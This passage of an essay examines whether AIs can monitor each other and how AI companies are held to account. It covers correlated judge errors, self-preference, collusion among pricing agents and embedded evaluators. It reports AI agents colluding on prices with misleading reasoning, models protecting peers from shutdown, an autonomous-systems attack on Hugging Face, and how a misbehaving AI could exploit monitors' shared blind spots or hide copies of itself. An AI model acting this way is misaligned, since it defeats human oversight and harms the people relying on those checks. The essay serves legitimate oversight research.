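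How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if it is easy to have the AI try the task again. An alarm that is right 8% of the time could justify blocking an action or taking a closer look, but not taking away an AI's kernel or rewarding its accuser.

A second monitor could examine the alarms more closely. If it had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 81 of the 90 true alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones. About 89% of the confirmed alarms would then be true, but nine more guilty AIs would be missed. If the second monitor made the same mistakes as the first, it would confirm all 999 false alarms, and the share of true ones would still be 8%.

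## Whether AIs are independent enough to check each other

A second monitor is useful only if it catches some of what the first one misses. In a society of AIs that check each other, the members must also gain more by exposing misconduct than by keeping quiet. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They know less about when models would keep quiet, and much of the evidence on that comes from experiments in which AIs compete on price.

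### Five checkers with a shared blind spot

In a hypothetical example, five AIs look for misconduct, and each misses 20% of cases. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that all five miss the same case is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032%. Shared mistakes could make that chance much higher.

Now suppose that 10% of cases fall in a blind spot that all five share. Each AI still misses 20% of cases overall, so it must miss about 11.1% of the cases outside the blind spot. The share of cases that all five miss is then

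0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵ ≈ 0.1, or about 10%.

That is about 300 times as many as before, even though each AI's accuracy is unchanged. Testing the AIs one at a time would not reveal the difference.

| Number of checkers | All miss, if misses are unrelated | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

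With the blind spot, checkers after the second add very little. The example may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that misconduct falls inside the blind spot only by chance. An AI that discovered the blind spot could misbehave only there, and all five checkers would miss all of its misconduct.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Mistakes that several AIs make on the same cases are called correlated errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for them in the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

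When two models both got a question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different developers.

Not all of this agreement is a bad sign, because on some questions the official answer is probably wrong and the models that agree on another one are right. Very accurate models make fewer real mistakes, so such questions would make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which might explain part of the trend. On other questions, one wrong answer is much more plausible than the rest. That explains why models agree on it, but checkers that all make the same mistake would still miss it in each other's work.

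In the same paper, one model graded others by comparing their answers with its own. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it gave no credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong. A weaker AI that checked a stronger one this way would raise false alarms when the stronger one was right and the weaker one was wrong.

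Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a more refined measure of similarity. Two models that each get half the questions right could fail on the same half or on opposite halves, and accuracy alone can't tell these apart. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

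Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracy, if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right 49% of the time, and both would choose the same wrong answer 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓), so chance agreement is 52%. If they give the same answer 76% of the time, their score is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 would mean they agree no more often than chance.

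CAPA also accounts for each model's confidence. Two models that choose different answers by a narrow margin score as more similar than two that do so with certainty.

Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and used CAPA to measure how similar each one was to models from other developers in its group. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and the questions were multiple choice, so it isn't certain that the trend holds for today's leading models or for the longer work that AI agents do. If it does, AIs will become less useful as checks on each other just as people come to rely on them more.

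### What nine judges are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of a group of 100 people had chosen. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about as much as

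*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. By this formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between 72.0% and 94%. People also share errors, but less than these models do, according to Kohli's figures.

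Brin's plan, however, needs only one honest informer to raise an alarm, so a majority vote is not quite the right test of it. All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of the questions, while each judge alone was wrong on 28% to 36%. Using several judges therefore has a real benefit, since at least one was right on about 95% of the questions.

It is hard to know which judge to believe. The nine judges were unanimous on only 319 questions, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. A court that investigated every disagreement would have to consider the other 681 questions and would still miss the 29 errors. People often disagree about questions of this kind, so AIs might do better with a clear case of fraud. But Kohli found about the same loss of independence on a different kind of task, in which the judges had to choose the better of two answers.

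### Judges that prefer their own work

Correlated errors would be a problem even if the checkers were impartial, but models also tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 620 clinical questions from American doctors to eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them.

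A model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one, so Ansari and colleagues compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking the other seven gave it. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did. All eight models did this, including some whose answers the others ranked among the weakest. Labelling each answer with the name of the model that wrote it slightly weakened the effect, so the bias doesn't seem to come from models favouring their own names.

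Other research suggests that earlier studies exaggerated models' preference for their own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model often misjudges its own answer on questions it finds hard, where it may be guessing. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model, and found that the judge often preferred that one too. This uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured preference on average, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

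Some preference remained, mostly in larger models. On one test of helpfulness, it was about zero for Qwen models with up to 3 billion weights, but about 12 percentage points for one with 32 billion. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), it found that greater capability does not reduce the bias and can make it worse.

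In the medical results, the eight models likely ranked their own answers higher than the other models did because each judged answers using the same learned information, right or wrong, that it had used to write its own. If so, the preference is another form of correlated error, in which the same model writes an answer and checks it. Guesswork alone can't explain the preference, because models ranking at random would on average have placed their own answers no higher than the others did.

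This would also explain why models favour others that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models to thousands of hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models with mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and those of a larger Llama model from Meta as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a similar preference among models that judge descriptions of images, in nine of twelve pairings of different Qwen-based models.

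An AI's preference for its own work does the most harm when that work isn't good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If models like these marked their own work generously, they could pass work that an employer would reject.

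### When competitors keep prices high

AIs with completely independent errors would still be poor checks on each other if they did better by keeping quiet. Competing sellers are also in a prisoner's dilemma, where betraying the others means undercutting their prices. The idea that independent algorithms might learn to charge "supracompetitive" prices, meaning prices above the competitive level, dates to around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026).

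In the best-known experiment, Calvano and colleagues (2020) used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of the profit from each. Programs that competed repeatedly for the same customers learned to charge prices above the competitive level. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes in a review of this research that they did so without communicating.

Fish and colleagues then tested language models in a similar market. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they wanted to find out whether the models would reach such prices without being told to collude. The models did. *Institutional AI* also describes a 2024 experiment in which language models with lasting memories ran competing firms and divided the market between them, each specialising in different goods.

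No agreement is necessary because the sellers meet again and again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price. One that undercuts the other earns 15 for a week, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn 5 a week from then on. If a seller values each week's profit at *w* times the profit of the week before, keeping the price high pays when

10 + 10*w* + 10*w*² + … > 15 + 5*w* + 5*w*² + …, which means *w* > 0.5.

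Two AIs could keep quiet about each other's misconduct for the same reason, even if they could not read each other's code. But a seller that loses customers can still retaliate the next week, while an AI that loses its kernel may not be able to. In that case, the silence would last only if other AIs punished the informer or the accused AI had evidence of its own to release. The pricing experiments also tend to involve few sellers, whereas Brin imagines many possible informers, any one of whom could report the misconduct.

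Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers and compared each model's written reasoning with its actions. The model that colluded most wrote openly that it aimed to cooperate, but gave a misleading account of how it arrived at its prices. The model that described its pricing most accurately also kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. A monitor that looks for dishonesty could miss a model that accurately describes every step but never calls the result collusion.

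AIs may also protect each other when they gain nothing by it. The models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* were more likely to protect another model from shutdown if it had been cooperative, so AIs that have worked together for a long time may be less reliable at reporting each other. Rotating auditors, as Olken suggests, could help here too.

### Making the checkers more independent

Using models from different developers is the remedy with the most evidence behind it, but it reduces correlated errors only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' data, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. Most of the agreement remained between models from different companies. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families but were worth only about two independent judges. Mixing developers works better against favouritism,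 and Ansari and colleagues recommend judging panels that span several model families.

Different training data might help more, since developers all draw on much of the same human writing. But these studies compared existing models, so they can't separate the effect of the data from other differences between companies. A proper test would make a model err differently without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues say that how to do this is an open problem. Their preliminary results on Mamba, a different type of neural network, suggest that changing the network's design may not be enough either.

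The researchers found that differences between models are valuable where they exist. They trained the stronger model in each of 12 pairs on the weaker model's answers, and it improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes.

When AIs have separate owners, one company can't order another's AIs to keep quiet, which removes one of the worst problems with Brin's plan. But in the pricing experiments, prices rose even though the programs had separate interests, with each earning profits only for its own firm. Separate owners also don't guarantee that the AIs will make different errors, because two companies can rent the same model.

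Another option is to reward AIs for disagreeing. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 theoretical model by Raghavan in which players gain by being both accurate and different from their competitors, so choosing a different AI from everyone else can be better than choosing the most accurate one. But rewarding disagreement alone would also reward AIs for disagreeing with the truth, much as Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to win with false objections.

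Brin could instead divide a fixed reward among all the AIs that report the same proven offence. If the reward were 100 units, five AIs that reported the same offence would get 20 each, while a lone reporter would get all 100. Each AI would then have a reason to look where the others weren't. This still wouldn't help with offences that none of them could recognise.

Mixing AIs with different incentives may also make collusion harder. Most pricing experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, but *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models agents that differ in patience. Impatient agents have more to gain by undercutting, so high prices are harder to sustain. In the example above, a seller that valued next week's profit at only 30% of this week's would cut its price at once.

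This complicates Brin's proposal, because his registered AIs are supposed to last a long time and care about their reputations. Long-lived AIs have the most to gain from continuing to keep quiet about each other's misconduct. Drexler's copies remember nothing between tasks, so they have no future gains to protect, but they also can't build a reputation for exposing misconduct. A mixture might work, with short-lived AIs doing the checking and longer-lived institutions keeping the records.

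The operator of such a system could also measure how independent the checkers are by planting known cases of misconduct. If the errors of the five checkers in the first example were unrelated, there would be about a 73% chance that every one of 1,000 planted cases would be caught by at least one checker. If they shared the blind spot, all five would miss about 100 of the cases. Planted cases can reveal only the blind spots that somebody thinks to test, and a checker that recognised them as tests might behave differently.

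People and simple programs are the checkers least like a language model. People are too slow to read everything, but they could examine a random sample of the cases that every AI had cleared, which would include any errors that all the AIs missed.

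## Whether AI companies can be held to account as governments are

AI companies own the computers that would run all these checks. They also choose which AIs do the checking, and could retrain or switch off one that reported something embarrassing. AIs that watch each other will therefore do the public little good unless somebody can hold the companies to account.

Brin compares companies that control the most powerful AIs to feudal lords, and much of his case for watching kings and officials applies to these companies too. They have reasons to hide misconduct and are bad at seeing their own mistakes. But the methods people used to restrain earlier elites may not work as well on a company with very capable AI.

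### Rulers need people who can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate or tell others what is going on. Exposure is dangerous to a ruler largely because people who learn of an abuse can stop helping with it. Hibbard feared that intelligent weapons would let an elite do without soldiers. AI that can do office work and research might let it do without most other people too.

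Suppose each person in a secret project independently has a 2% chance of exposing it. A project with 100 people then has a 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% chance of staying secret, while one with 10 people has an 82% chance. If AIs did the work of the other 90 people, they might expose the project too, as Claude did at the simulated version of Anthropic. But the builder trains the AIs, and 90 copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so they would add little more protection than one copy.

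*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A company that replaces its staff with AI may only want to cut costs, but if every employer does the same, people will have much less to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI. This is a serious problem for Brin's argument, because everyone could see it happening and still be unable to stop it.

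*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt because AI companies need customers with money to spend and governments that keep order, and they might have neither if most people lost their incomes.

AI companies already give AI much of their own work. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Engineers still direct and review the work.

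By the autumn there was also an outside estimate from METR, a non-profit evaluator. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The speed-up was 1.9 times on the main measure (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

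For now, though, AI companies still depend on many people. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and most of the company's employees threatened to leave unless he came back. The board agreed to his return within days. The staff had power over the company, although they used it to overrule the people whose job was to hold Altman to account. The same threat would matter less to a company whose AIs could do its employees' work. Suppliers may keep their leverage longer than staff, because a company whose AIs write all its software would still need others to make its chips and generate its electricity.

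### Watching a company doesn't explain its AI

When a mayor awards a contract to his cousin, an auditor can learn most of what matters from the paperwork. But an AI company could follow every procedure it has published and still produce an AI that behaves badly, because its engineers train the AI rather than write its behaviour line by line. The result may surprise them as much as anyone else.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could show to be false. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control. If an AI does well on a test of good behaviour, training may just have taught it to do well on that kind of test.

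An accountant can compare a company's books with agreed rules, but someone assessing an AI mostly has to make a judgement. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so others can argue about it. This resembles Brin's view of how science finds errors, and it suggests that public monitoring may be more useful for AI than it was for roads in Java, where trained auditors knew what to look for.

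Outsiders can also catch bad reasoning about a model that nobody fully understands. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the argument relied on a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

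METR said it would probably disagree with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also expected Anthropic to revise the report. For METR to make these judgments, Anthropic had to write down its reasoning and let an unsympathetic reader examine it, but METR did not have to read the model's mind.

### Harm that nobody can undo

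Elections, lawsuits and prison sentences mostly come after the harm. They are often good enough for a stolen road budget, since a village can demand the money back or choose another head, but they would be no use after an engineered pandemic, or after an AI had taken control from the people who might have punished its builder.

Even a company that expects to survive and face a court may have too little to lose to be deterred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would gain $20 billion by releasing a model without further tests, and that doing so creates a 1% chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, five times the gain. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, half of what it would gain. More transparency would not change the calculation, because the company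 already expects to lose everything if the disaster happens.

The best reply is that people can act on smaller failures before a large one. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the details came out, Altman promised independent evaluators access to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents.

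This is encouraging, but it relies on small failures coming first and becoming known. If each failure hurt the company badly, the company would have more reason to hide the next one. A government could instead punish dangerous conduct whether or not it causes harm, as it does with drunk driving, but it would need someone who could see that conduct as it happened.

### Models that outsiders haven't seen

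Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests AIs for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because developers use their models internally long before releasing them. During that time, a model with bad aims could set up secret copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor.

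Testing only the model also reveals little about the company, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do after an alarm. Apollo says the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

Internal models can also be far ahead of what the public has seen. Anthropic repeatedly tests how much its models can speed up training code. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

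Brin's accountability arenas allow secrecy before the public test. This makes sense when a bad theory or product can do little damage until it comes out. An AI that writes code and has access to the internet can do damage while still in development, so the public test may come too late to prevent it.

But companies can give outsiders access earlier, and some have begun to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies used themselves. The companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions other than what METR noted.

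### What the public and competitors can see

Ordinary people see mainly what AI companies choose to publish, which is far less than they would see of the police through a camera in the control room. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score how much AI developers disclose, gave an average score of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies, so the drop doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive.

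Competitors have more expertise than the public, and Brin would expect them to be keener to find faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models, publishing the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned overall than Claude Opus 4, meaning it behaved more as its developer intended. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they made fewer false statements than OpenAI's models, which answered more often. But o3 was better than Claude at resisting attempts to get round its safeguards.

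Each company learned something about its own models from the other's tests. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single research team can explore every useful idea for a test, a modest version of Brin's argument that rivals find errors.

The exercise was also friendly, since both companies agreed to it and Anthropic published a result favorable to its competitor. This makes the findings more believable than if they had come from an attack, but the exercise depended on goodwill, and a company with something serious to hide could decline to take part. Because the tests covered released models, they did not address the problem of secret internal use.

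### When restraint looks like collusion

Competition law makes it harder for AI companies to go beyond testing and restrain each other. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

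The suit is only an allegation, and it doesn't threaten everything rivals might do. A company can normally test a competitor's public model and publish the result without restricting competition. The risk comes when companies agree on a response. If one company refused to do business with a reckless developer, the developer would go elsewhere, but if several refused together, they might be accused of running an illegal boycott. Brin's plan relies on this sort of joint refusal as the punishment for unregistered AIs.

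A slowdown has the same difficulty. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if it could verify that other leading laboratories were doing the same, since a company that stopped alone would fall behind. The companies would therefore have to coordinate, and customers have reason to be suspicious when competitors coordinate, because an agreement to delay dangerous models could also protect the companies' profits.

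Letting rival AI companies cooperate against a danger could also let them collude against the public. People who want AIs to check each other have much the same worry about the AIs. An antitrust exemption that covered only the exchange of safety information, with an outsider present, would be easier to defend than one that let companies agree on when to release their products.

### Assessors inside the companies

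AI companies took an important step in 2026 by bringing in outside assessors. Amodei promised in September to give evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and Altman made a similar promise. The companies had also pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators in a voluntary accord with the White House.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but thought that some of the relevant information would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. It said evaluators could see this information and tell the public what they concluded. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic compared the evaluators with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee.

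In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table below compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of these assessors at OpenAI.

| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Its findings, with no company veto | Material in set categories, which Anthropic interprets |
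| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, but nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected safety tests and past transcripts | Results about released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

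Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training when a model earns rewards for good results. Goodfire will examine models' internal calculations, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this sounds a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme and thinks all four choices are good, but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

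Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the sort that most needs outside scrutiny, but can't publish any results about it.

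Other critics told NPR that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before they speak substantively with any employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. This would presumably put off an employee who wanted to report misconduct. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

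The terms have still improved. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduced contracts that required outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Transluce now has editorial control over its report, apart from the redactions and the ban on internal models. It can also disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

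### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of what a resident assessor can achieve. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there. They interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

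They found a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. In August the company reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it also put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two, and considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But there it added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

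The public statement sounded more certain and more reassuring than the private one, though it wasn't false. Someone without access to both could not have known about the difference. The difference also mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

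METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it was less able to show its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made the redactions and whether they mattered.

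Anthropic's reason is hard to dismiss, since Bostrom had warned that sharing technical advances could intensify a race. But it means that disclosing a company's conduct without its designs is harder than the different meanings of "open" might suggest. METR could not have shown how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research without revealing some of how Anthropic did that research. Readers have to trust METR about the hidden evidence, which is the kind of trust that Cotra wanted to avoid. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

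### Inspectors whom the companies choose

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

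METR's published criticisms count against the idea that it simply protects the companies it assesses. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic still let it in. The objection about authority is much stronger, because a bank can't dismiss its government examiner for writing an unwelcome report, but an AI company can let a voluntary arrangement lapse. An assessor who wants to be invited back has some reason to be gentle, even if nobody mentions it.

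Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Another of its evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but it could lose a lot of business if the two fell out. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

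These arrangements most resemble the audits in Java, which worked better than public meetings there, but the Javanese villages didn't choose their auditors or decide which parts of the accounts the public could read. The arrangements have little in common with Brin's open city, and only the exchange of tests in 2025 involved rivals checking each other.

Like those auditors, METR depends on other people to act on its findings. NPR reports that after METR's November report, some people in the field called for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. METR itself can't stop Anthropic from training or using a model. At OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can see information that the public can't and has the authority to delay a release, but it is part of the organisation it oversees.

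Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support resident evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a government chose the evaluators and guaranteed their access, a company could no longer end an inspection because it disliked the results, and the evaluators would be much more like bank examiners.
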